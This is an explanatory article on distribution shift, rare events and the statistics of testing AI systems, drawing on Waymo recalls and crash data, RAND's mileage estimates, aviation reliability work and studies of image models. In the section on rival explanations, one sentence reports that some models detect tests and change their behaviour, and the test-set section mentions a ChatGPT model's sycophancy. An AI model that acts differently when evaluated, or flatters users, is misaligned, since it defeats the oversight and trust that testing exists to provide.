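# Distribution shift and rare events as the gap between testing AI systems and deploying them

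## Distribution shift and rare events explained

Distribution shift and rare events are two reasons an AI system that passed its tests can fail once people rely on it. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested the system and those it meets in use. Rare events are conditions so infrequent that a test of ordinary size will probably contain none of them. On 20 April 2026, for example, an empty driverless car belonging to the American company Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled the driving software of 3,791 vehicles over the fault, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which the company filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

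Most modern AI systems learn from examples. Developers collect data, fit a model to one part of it and measure the model's performance on another part they held back. How informative that measurement is depends on where the data came from. Statisticians describe this using a distribution, which is the set of situations a system may encounter and how often each occurs. For a driverless car, the distribution includes rain and the fraction of driving that takes place in it. The training distribution supplies the examples a model learns from, the test distribution supplies the cases developers test it on, and the deployment distribution is what the system encounters when people use it.

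If test cases are drawn independently from the deployment distribution, the share that fail is a fair estimate of the failure rate in use, meaning failures per unit of exposure, such as per mile or per conversation. Developers commonly assume that the test and deployment distributions match. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review from the University of York, call this the "closed-world assumption". The Stanford roboticists Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, say it is often unrealistic. The term "test data" can mislead, because robotics papers tend to use it for anything a robot meets after training, including in deployment. Research on language models more often distinguishes testing from deployment. For example, Jones, Tong and colleagues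 (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, use separate symbols for the evaluation and deployment distributions.

Developers approve a system only for certain places, weather, speeds and uses, which together make up its operating domain (engineers usually say "operational design domain"). Hodge and colleagues give the example of a system that reads traffic signs for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside its domain, so safety claims about the system don't cover it. They do cover a rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images, even though the model may never have learned it. An exception is a situation the system meets in operation that it was not prepared for or handles wrongly. Waymo's interim response to its flooded road was to shrink the domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars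 away from fast roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding.

### How distributions shift

Write *x* for an input, such as a camera image, and *y* for the right answer, such as "pedestrian". The joint distribution P(*x*, *y*) is the probability of meeting that input and that answer together, and it splits in two ways:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*y* | *x*) P(*x*) = P(*x* | *y*) P(*y*)

Here P(*y* | *x*) is the probability of an answer given the input, and P(*x* | *y*) is the probability of an input given the answer. Researchers sort shifts by which of these factors changes.

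In a **covariate shift**, the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same. Sinha and colleagues imagine a delivery drone whose makers trained its vision on daytime pictures and then fly it at night. The correct label for a tree is still "tree", but the images are darker than anything in the training data. Hodge and colleagues list ordinary causes of such shifts, including a camera that begins to blur, a software module that uses Celsius while the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit, more fog than the designers expected, and a car built for American roads whose owner takes it to Britain. They also list biased sampling, where some situations are too expensive or dangerous to collect data on, so the data set is skewed before the system is deployed.

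In a **label shift**, the mix of outcomes changes, but the inputs that go with each outcome look the same as before. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector used in a new country where more people walk. Pedestrians there look much like those in the old country, but a model that has learned how rarely pedestrians appeared before will tend to predict "no pedestrian" when an image is unclear, so it will miss more pedestrians in the new country.

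In a **concept shift**, the inputs stay the same but the right answer changes. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of a sudden change in loan policy, after which the same applicant with the same papers deserves a different decision. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that estimates what students know, calls this perhaps the hardest of the three shifts to adapt to, since P(*y* | *x*) is what such a model tries to learn. Concept shift is also hard to detect, because monitoring only the inputs will not reveal it. Developers have to get the new correct answers from another source.

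Real changes do not always fit one of these categories. The credit-scoring paper counts rising wages as a covariate shift, because incomes drift upward and a model based on income slowly fails. But if the same salary comes to indicate a worse risk than it once did, the right answer has changed too. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) describes the difference between covariate and label shift as subtle, and usage also varies. Hodge and colleagues count the arrival of an entirely new class of object as label shift, though a definition limited to changes in proportions would not cover it. The categories are still useful because the fixes differ. When only the inputs have changed, developers who know the new frequencies can reweight their old data to match. Reweighting cannot account for a loan policy introduced after the lender collected the data.

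### Rarity without any shift

Even if developers take their test cases from exactly the distribution the system will meet, the test can miss failures because it is finite and usually much smaller than the deployment. A tail event is a situation so infrequent that a test of ordinary size is unlikely to contain it. Whether a situation qualifies depends on the size of the test as well as on how often the situation occurs. For example, something that happens once in 10,000 cases is a tail event for a test of 1,000 cases but routine in a test of a million.

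Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets for language models at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. In their running example, a model should refuse to explain how to make chlorine gas. It may refuse every such request in the evaluation, but with enough further attempts of the same kind, one may well succeed. A small trial with real users would help with distribution shift because it supplies real queries, though not future ones. It would do little about the difference in scale, which matters a great deal when a single failure would be catastrophic. Fairly simple statistics can be used to calculate how many tests are needed to detect a rare failure.

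Rare events also cause problems during training. Sinha and colleagues point out that a model may predict poorly on rare inputs even when the training and deployment distributions are identical, because its finite training set contained too few of them. The situations that are scarce in the test are therefore often the ones the system handles worst, and developers have little chance of discovering this.

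### The failure rate as a weighted sum

Both effects fit in one formula. Divide everything a system may meet into kinds of situation that do not overlap and that together leave nothing out. Let *p*ₖ be the frequency of kind *k*, as a share of all cases, and let *r*ₖ be the system's failure rate within that kind. The overall failure rate *R* is then

*R* = *p*₁*r*₁ + *p*₂*r*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*r*ₙ

Suppose an AI system handles only two kinds of cases, ordinary and unusual. It fails on 0.1% of ordinary cases and 40% of unusual ones. Unusual cases make up 0.1% of the test but 1% of real use.

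| | Test | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unusual cases | 0.1% | 1% |
| Failures from ordinary cases | 99.9% × 0.1% ≈ 0.10% | 99% × 0.1% ≈ 0.10% |
| Failures from unusual cases | 0.1% × 40% = 0.04% | 1% × 40% = 0.40% |
| Overall failure rate | about 0.14% | about 0.50% |

The system is identical in both columns, but its failure rate is about three and a half times as high in use as in the test, purely because the mix of ordinary and unusual cases is different. Unusual cases cause fewer than a third of the failures in the test and about 80% of them in use, so a team that sets its priorities by the test results will spend most of its effort on the ordinary cases.

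These figures are averages over many possible tests, but a developer runs only one. A test of 2,000 cases contains two unusual cases on average. The chance that it contains none is 0.999 multiplied by itself 2,000 times, or about 13.5%. Because the system handles unusual cases correctly 60% of the time, there is a larger chance, about 45%, that the test records no failure on an unusual case and gives the developer no sign that the weakness exists.

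The example also shows the effects of distribution shift and rarity separately. If the shift were removed by raising unusual cases to 1% of the test, 2,000 test cases would include about 20 unusual ones and about eight failures on them, which a developer would be unlikely to miss. If the shift were instead removed by lowering unusual cases to 0.1% of real use, the test's average failure rate of 0.14% would be correct. But a million uses would still include about 1,000 unusual cases, the system would fail on about 400 of them, and a single test of 2,000 cases would still have a 45% chance of recording no such failure.

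This arithmetic assumes that the failure rate within each kind of case stays constant as the frequencies change, which can be false. In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop and occasionally request confirmation before they proceed, a procedure that had worked in smaller outages. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but the requests arrived in a concentrated spike, a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Because the cars shared one confirmation process, the sudden rise in the frequency of dark signals made each crossing more likely to go wrong. A test that presented dark signals one at a time would not have revealed this, however many it included.

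### The claim and its rivals

People often claim that distribution shift and rare events are the main reason tested AI systems fail in use. The linguist Christopher Potts gave a version of this claim in Stanford HAI's *Grading on a Curve?* (2020). Two systems had narrowly beaten humans on a reading test in 2018, but their scores fell when researchers added one irrelevant sentence to each passage, while human readers did as well as before. Potts's explanation was that nothing guarantees that real examples will resemble the training data. It is now close to official opinion that some gap exists between testing and use. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, the work of more than a hundred experts, for the finding that evaluations often fail to predict real-world performance, though this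 finding does not establish the cause.

The claim that AI systems fail in use because the situation is new is easy to make true by definition. No situation exactly repeats a test case, so after any failure one can say that the situation was new. Sinha and colleagues criticize this habit, writing that people attribute failures to out-of-distribution data "in a catch-all manner". The claim is meaningful only if failures can have other causes, and there are at least three candidates.

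A software change can also make earlier test results misleading. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behaviour to a 20 August release that changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. After the change, the software sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus and moved the car out of the way. In the formula, the new release raised *r*ₖ for stopped school buses, so test results for the old release were for a different system. The reason a system fails can differ from the reason its tests missed the failure. Rarity may still explain why nobody caught this error before release, if the tests included few such stops.

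A system can also recognise a situation but rank its aims badly. Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones in April and May 2026, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. Training on more pictures of construction zones might fix a failure of recognition, but it would not by itself correct the priorities of a car that already recognises them. The "and/or" leaves it unclear how much each fault contributed.

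The third candidate explanation is an unrealistic test environment, in which the test cases are representative but the system around them differs from the one in production. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had a new OpenAI model answer real conversations from an earlier model's users, and used the answers to forecast how often it would misbehave after release. For one type of misbehaviour, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and later measured 35.2. They then separated the error due to changes in what users wrote from the error due to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently in production. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, instead of 21.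 AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that some models can also tell a test from real use and change their behaviour. One could call all of this distribution shift in a broad sense, since the model does receive different inputs, but that label would lead a developer to look for more representative prompts instead of fixing the simulator.

The flooded road case is hard to classify. Deep water on a 40 mph road is uncommon, so it could count as a tail event. But the car detected the water and kept going, which looks more like a bad decision about a hazard it had recognised. Waymo gave no cause in its filing.

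## How much testing a rare failure requires

Whatever causes a rare failure, a test can reveal it only if it runs long enough for the failure to happen. A good system will usually pass a short test with no failures, so testers need to know how much a clean result proves.

### The rule of three

Suppose a developer runs *n* independent trials and the system fails each one with probability *p*. The chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the smaller that chance, so a long clean run makes large values of *p* hard to believe. Statisticians conventionally draw the line at the value of *p* for which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

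(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which leaves

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the **rule of three**, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure. The true rate may be far lower. If it were 3/*n* or higher, *n* trials would produce a failure at least 95% of the time. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/*n*. The 95% bound rises to 4.7/*n* if the test produces one failure and 6.3/*n* if it produces two.

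In 2013, US roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse, it would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death. To show with the same confidence that a language model misbehaves in fewer than one in 10 million conversations, it would have to complete 30 million conversations without a failure. If the model instead passes a test of 1,000 queries, a typical size for an evaluation set, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3%, which is 30,000 times the target.

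Developers can run many copies of a language model at once, so generating 30 million conversations is easier than driving 275 million miles. But a person or another model has to judge every conversation, and a judge that misses half of the failures doubles the bound on the failure rate. The rule also only holds if trials are independent. In the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars got into difficulty at the same time for the same reason. When failures cluster like that, a million miles provide less information than they would if the trials were independent.

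### The RAND study

By the end of 2015, Google's driverless car project, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles and had 11 crashes. One comparison had already found that this was too few miles to draw any conclusions about injuries or deaths. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how many miles would be enough. They asked three questions, each for deaths, injuries and crashes, and converted the answers into years of driving by a hypothetical fleet of 100 cars running nonstop at an average of 25 mph.

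| Miles needed | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show, without any failure, that the rate is no higher than this | 275 million (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| To estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| To show that the car is 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

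The top row uses the rule of three. It gives a lower limit, because a real fleet will have some failures. The middle row depends on the number of failures observed. The uncertainty in a count of *x* rare events is roughly √*x*, so a 95% interval of plus or minus 20% requires (1.96 ÷ 0.2)², or about 96 failures. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles to observe 96 deaths.

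The bottom row compares two rates. If human drivers have rate *H* and the car has a lower rate *λ*, the mileage required is

*n* = *λ* × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (*H* − *λ*))²

The 1.645 limits to 5% the chance of declaring the car better when it is not. The 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Without it, the requirement falls to 5 billion miles, but the test would miss the improvement half the time. Because the gap between the rates is squared, small improvements take far more miles to confirm. Kalra and Paddock calculate that confirming a 5% improvement over human drivers would take 215 billion miles.

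Large improvements take far fewer miles to demonstrate. The formula is unreliable when it predicts only a handful of failures, but an exact calculation with the same error limits gives about 580 million miles for a car that cuts deaths by 80% and about 8 million for one that cuts injuries by 80%. A comparison of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, summarised in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), found a rate of injury crashes 80% below the human rate. An improvement that large explains why Paddock was too pessimistic in 2016 in saying, as the trade magazine Automotive Fleet reported, that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety.

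Kalra and Paddock also assumed that the human rate is known exactly, which they acknowledge is optimistic. Drivers leave many crashes unreported, and the rate changes over time. US deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014, which would make the first answer roughly 215 to 270 million miles. Treating the human rate as uncertain would increase the mileage needed for a comparison. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release and need other methods, such as simulation, and that some uncertainty would remain even then.

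### Proving very high reliability

Aviation engineers met a harder version of this problem decades earlier. Civil airliners were required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

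In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would average ten billion hours between failures, so a tester running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies the wait would still be 114 years, and a single failure is a poor basis for estimating a rate.

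Engineers hoped to avoid this by extrapolating. As they find and fix bugs, the failure rate drops, and a "reliability growth model" extends the trend to predict the rate after the latest fix. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from a program whose failure probability had dropped from 98% per input to under 0.1% over six stages of bug removal. If that trend continued, the program would meet the one-in-a-billion target once engineers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

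Littlewood and Strigini explain why testing has diminishing returns. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, so later testing finds only bugs that rarely cause failures, and finds them slowly. In their data from a command and control system, raising the average time between failures less than fourfold took nearly twelve times as much testing. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

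Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely in use but can process them quickly in a test. If a system gets one input a day and each takes a tenth of a second to test, their estimate of a million years of testing falls to 1.3 years. Flight control gets no such reduction because it receives ten or more inputs a second in use. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that very high reliability is very hard to demonstrate with it.

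### Using prior evidence

The rule of three treats the assessor as knowing nothing before the test. Bayesian statistics instead starts from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the assessor already believes about the failure rate, and updates it with the test results. A common choice for rare events, the gamma distribution, works like imaginary data. The assessor starts as if they had already seen *a* failures in *b* miles. After *k* failures in *n* real miles, the updated estimate of the failure rate is

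(*a* + *k*) ÷ (*b* + *n*)

With *a* = 1 and no failures in testing, the probability that the true rate exceeds some limit *L* is e^(−*L*(*b* + *n*)), which falls to 5% when *b* + *n* = 3/*L*. The total is the same as in the rule of three, but the prior accounts for *b* of those miles. An assessor who considers simulations and engineering analysis worth 200 million failure-free miles needs only 75 million more on the road to reach 275 million.

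*b* is hard to justify. Suppose the 200 million miles are simulated and the assessor counts each as a real mile. If a simulated mile is worth only a tenth of a real one, the road test should have been 255 million miles long instead of 75 million. The shorter test may not expose the mistake, because a car exactly as deadly as the average human driver would have about a 44% chance of completing it without a death. Most of the confidence then comes from the prior, which the road test does little to check.

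With very weak prior evidence, an assessor who has seen *n* miles without a failure should give only even odds that the next *n* will also be failure-free. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining test results with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, raises the level of reliability one can demonstrate, but not enough for the most demanding requirements.

### New releases and unrepresentative miles

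All these calculations assume that developers test one unchanging system, but developers keep changing it, and a fix can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the possible harm from a bad fix has no upper limit, and that the only way to be confident in a fix seems to be to run the new version for a long time without the fix causing a failure. The concern is practical, as some Waymo cars drove past stopped school buses after an August 2025 release.

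In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, argues that companies should "reset the odometer" after every major update. Waymo instead pools the miles from all releases on *Safety Impact*, its page of crash statistics. It argues that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics, that recent driving dominates the total anyway, and that researchers routinely pool versions when they study other safety technology.

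The testing time a reset would add depends on the outcome being measured. Waymo reports more than 4 million driverless miles a week. At that pace, a single release would have to stay in service for about 69 weeks without a death to match the 2013 human rate by the rule of three. In six weeks, or 24 million miles, human drivers would have about 90 injury crashes at Waymo's benchmark rate, while Waymo's vehicles would have 16 at their average rate. A company could therefore compare each release with human drivers on injuries, but not deaths, after a few weeks.

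Pooling can also hide a bad release. If one release had ten times Waymo's usual rate of injury crashes and stayed on the road for a week, the pooled rate would rise only from 0.67 to about 0.76 per million miles. The weekly count would jump from about 3 to 27, so anyone who looked at the same data week by week would see the problem.

Test miles must also resemble the miles driven in deployment. On the types of road Waymo uses, human drivers have about four times as many serious crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so a clean record in Phoenix is weaker evidence about San Francisco than its mileage suggests. When a fleet moves to a new city or installs new software, an assessor can give old miles partial weight, for example by counting each as half a mile, but choosing the weight again requires judgement. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational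 Design Domain Shift* (2026) addresses the same problem for insurers, who must decide how much a fleet's past record should count once its operating domain changes. Developers can also deliberately test more on difficult situations and then correct the results for the oversampling, a method called importance sampling.

### What driverless fleets have established

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, nearly the mileage in Kalra and Paddock's first answer. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, adjusting for where in each city its cars drive.

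| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

All three differences are far too large to be due to chance. Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over that distance, and Waymo had about three. The reduction varied by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. It had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, compared with an expected 13, and that difference is not statistically significant.

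A record of no crashes is hard to interpret without the number expected over the same miles. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it had none in those cities. At human crash rates, the expected numbers were about 10, 3.6 and 1.9. Human drivers would have less than a 0.01% chance of avoiding serious crashes over the Los Angeles miles, about 3% over the Austin miles and 15% over the Atlanta miles, so the Atlanta result could easily be luck.

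In January 2026, Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's transport technology centre, told Zipper that no unbiased, transparent analysis had yet appeared. In July, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, published one. According to the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its researchers reviewed companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate for all such crashes was only 35% lower than that of human drivers, and in Austin, where there was little data, it was 4% higher.

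IIHS still had to rely on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other companies publish none, so nobody outside them can calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies that report to NHTSA. Its results are consistent with Waymo's large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but the mix doesn't show how often crashes happen. Insurance claims provide another check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports that an analysis by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, covering 25.3 million miles, found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall and 90% fewer than for people in recent car models.

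Some objections concern the comparison with human drivers. Koopman notes that Waymo's cars drive around half of their California miles without passengers, so they have fewer people in them to hurt. This probably accounts for part of the injury result, but Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes that set them off fell by 95%. The result also depends on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. A report by a group called Impact NYC found that Waymo had a higher rate of serious crashes than New York's existing for-hire fleet. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, quotes the report but rejects this finding. Waymo says it cannot make such comparisons because no public data include both crashes and mileage for taxi and ride-hailing drivers.

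The evidence also covers a limited range of driving conditions. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, because the company has driven too little on them, and its current cities get little or no snow. Within those conditions, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, since the company's count, the IIHS study and the insurance claims are consistent.

No such conclusion is possible yet for deaths. By January 2026, Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, pointed out to Zipper that this rate is higher than the national average of about one death per 80 million miles. But two events are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles, or from less than a fifth to more than four times the national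 average. Even if Waymo had no further fatal crash by June, the 95% upper bound would be about 2.3 per 100 million, still well above that average. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to judge deaths separately. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take around 2 billion miles. At 4 million miles a week, that is more than eight years away, though a growing fleet would shorten the wait.

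This is consistent with Kalra and Paddock's claim about testing before release. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, and the 271 million miles were driven by driverless cars on public roads, most of them in commercial service. Waymo describes the crash statistics as a check after deployment and relies on a separate safety review to decide whether a release is ready. Kalra and Paddock expected that some of the evidence would have to come after deployment, and proposed pilot programmes in which developers, insurers, government and consumers would share the liability.

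## What controlled tests leave out

The rule of three assumes that test cases are a random sample of real use. Developers seldom have such a sample before release, so they build a test set, a fixed collection of inputs with agreed answers. Scores are easy to compare because every model gets the same inputs. But each step in building the set tends to remove cases that the system will encounter later.

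### How a test set loses unusual cases

People can only write tests for failures they have thought of, and they also decide which of those failures matter most. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that a new ChatGPT model went through at the time. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch.

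The builders then clean the data. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) built *LAION-C*, an image recognition test, from photos in 16 categories, including dogs, chairs and boats. They removed by hand any photo that contained an object from a second category or required particular cultural knowledge. This is sensible because a photo of a dog on a chair would have two right answers, but a camera in someone's home will record such scenes.

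Suppose the cases that cleaning removes make up 5% of real use, and the system fails on 30% of them but on only 2% of the rest. The failure rate would be 2% in the test but 3.4% in use (95% × 2% + 5% × 30%). A larger test would help to find a tail event, but it would not close this gap, because the removed cases are missing from a test of any size.

A test set also fixes the conditions a model is tested under. Its images come from particular cameras, and its medical records from particular hospitals in particular years. *The way we train AI is fundamentally flawed* (Heaven, 2020) gives the example of a model that learned to spot disease in high-quality images but struggles with blurry or cropped ones from a cheap camera in a busy clinic.

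A test set does not change in response to the system being tested. In use, a chatbot's reply affects what the user writes next, and a medical alert may lead a doctor to order a treatment that then becomes part of the patient's record. Errors can build up over such a sequence, and a test made of separate questions will not show this.

### Equal scores, different models

Two models can earn the same score for different reasons. Suppose every camel in a set of test photos stands on sand and every cow on grass, an example adapted from Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). A model that has learned the shapes of the animals and a model that has learned the colour of the ground will both score 100%. The test can't distinguish between them because it has no photos that break the pattern, such as a cow on a beach.

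D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process **underspecified** if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from a mismatch between the data and the task, as in a set of skin images where doctors had drawn in ink around lesions they judged cancerous. The best-scoring model has to use the ink, so every well-trained model will have the same fault once the ink is gone. When training is underspecified, the fault can differ from model to model, and which model the developer gets depends on chance.

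D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier 50 times on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos. They changed only the random seed, which sets the model's starting values. They then tested all 50 models on ordinary photos, on photos with severe artificial damage, and on ObjectNet, a collection of photos showing objects in varied settings and positions.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 models |
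|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photos | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The models scored almost the same on ordinary photos, but their scores varied 24 times as much on pixelated ones. A model's score on ordinary photos did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones.

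Heaven reported that underspecification could be an even bigger problem than data shift. If that refers to the size of the drop, this experiment does not support it. All 50 models lost about 56 points on pixelated photos, far more than the differences between them. Underspecification accounts for the uncertainty around that average. The experiment may understate the effect of underspecification, though, because changing the seed samples only the models that this one training process tends to produce. Other models with the same test score could differ more.

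The differences also appeared in a system meant for clinics. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, again changing only the seed, this time in the last stage of training. The training images came from four types of camera. On images from a fifth type, the versions' accuracy varied more than on the standard test, and the smaller number of images (287 against 3,712) did not easily explain the difference. Two versions gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed on the fifth. A clinic with the fifth camera could receive either version and could not tell from the standard test which one it had.

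D'Amour and colleagues recommend a separate stress test for every behaviour that the ordinary test does not guarantee. This works for a change that a developer can anticipate, such as a new camera, but someone still has to think of each behaviour to test it.

### Measured drops under shift

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known attempt to measure how much realistic shifts lower models' scores. It collects ten data sets in which the training and test cases come from different places, times or people, and compares each model's score under the shift with its score without it.

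| Task | What changed | Score without the shift | Score under the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | New hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Identifying animals (F1 score, averaged over species) | New camera locations | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Detecting toxic comments | Worst demographic group instead of the average | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | Later years, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
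| Completing code | New code repositories | 75.4% | 67.9% |

A model can score lower in a new place because the task is harder there, rather than because of the shift. Koh and colleagues faced this problem with a model trained to find wheat heads in European fields and tested on North American ones. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder for any model to pick out. They therefore trained a second model on a mixture that included North American images and tested both on North American fields. The second model scored 63.3% and the first 49.6%, so most of that gap probably comes from unfamiliarity. The tumour result has no such control, so part of its 23-point drop could be because tumours are harder to detect at the new hospital.

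Koh and colleagues also chose only data sets with large drops in performance. They left out several others they examined because the shift made little difference, including one on recognising objects seen from cars in different locations and one on judging the sentiment of Yelp reviews by new users. WILDS is therefore good evidence that realistic shifts can greatly reduce performance, but it cannot show how often they do.

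The models in WILDS were small by current standards. Large models now train first on huge collections of web data, which changes what counts as a shift. Li and colleagues found that blur, noise and compression damage, which researchers had long used as unfamiliar conditions, are common in web images. A high score on such a test may mean only that the model has seen similar damage before. They designed six highly artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photo from tiny unrelated pictures. The scores of nine models trained on the same web data varied much more on the new test than on older ones. The best models still matched or beat the best of 19 human participants, so their robustness cannot all be due to familiarity.

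Results on realistic data are more modest. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) compared pretrained models with models trained from scratch. With one training method, pretraining raised the average score from 57.6 to 80.8 on data sets with artificial shifts, and from 48.9 to 65.9 on real ones, which included the WILDS tumour, wildlife and satellite tasks. For models that work on tables of data, *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that a small gap remained with every kind of pretraining. The group with the largest average gap lost about 0.019 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and a few models in other groups did slightly better under the shift.

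### When test scores predict the ranking

Even when scores drop on shifted data, a developer can often use ordinary test scores to tell which model will do best. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's score on familiar data against its score on shifted data, using scales that stretch out differences near 0% and 100%. In many cases the points fell almost exactly on a straight line.

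R² measures how well such a line fits, as the share of the variation it accounts for. It was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models tested on a newly collected version of ImageNet, and 0.984 for 162 models on the WILDS satellite task. Models usually lost accuracy on the new data, but the losses followed a regular pattern, so models that were more accurate on the original data were also more accurate on the new data.

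This is compatible with what D'Amour and colleagues found. Miller and colleagues compared models with widely different test scores, whereas the 50 retrained classifiers all scored within about half a point of one another. A test can separate a good model from a poor one without being useful for comparing two that are nearly tied. Developers often have to choose between nearly tied models, because the candidates for release are usually the best few they have.

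The line also does not hold under some shifts. On the tumour task, models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored between about 50%, the same as guessing, and 95% at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread, but artificially varying the training images reduced it considerably. The new hospital stained and photographed its tissue differently, and training on the familiar slides did little to teach models to ignore those details.

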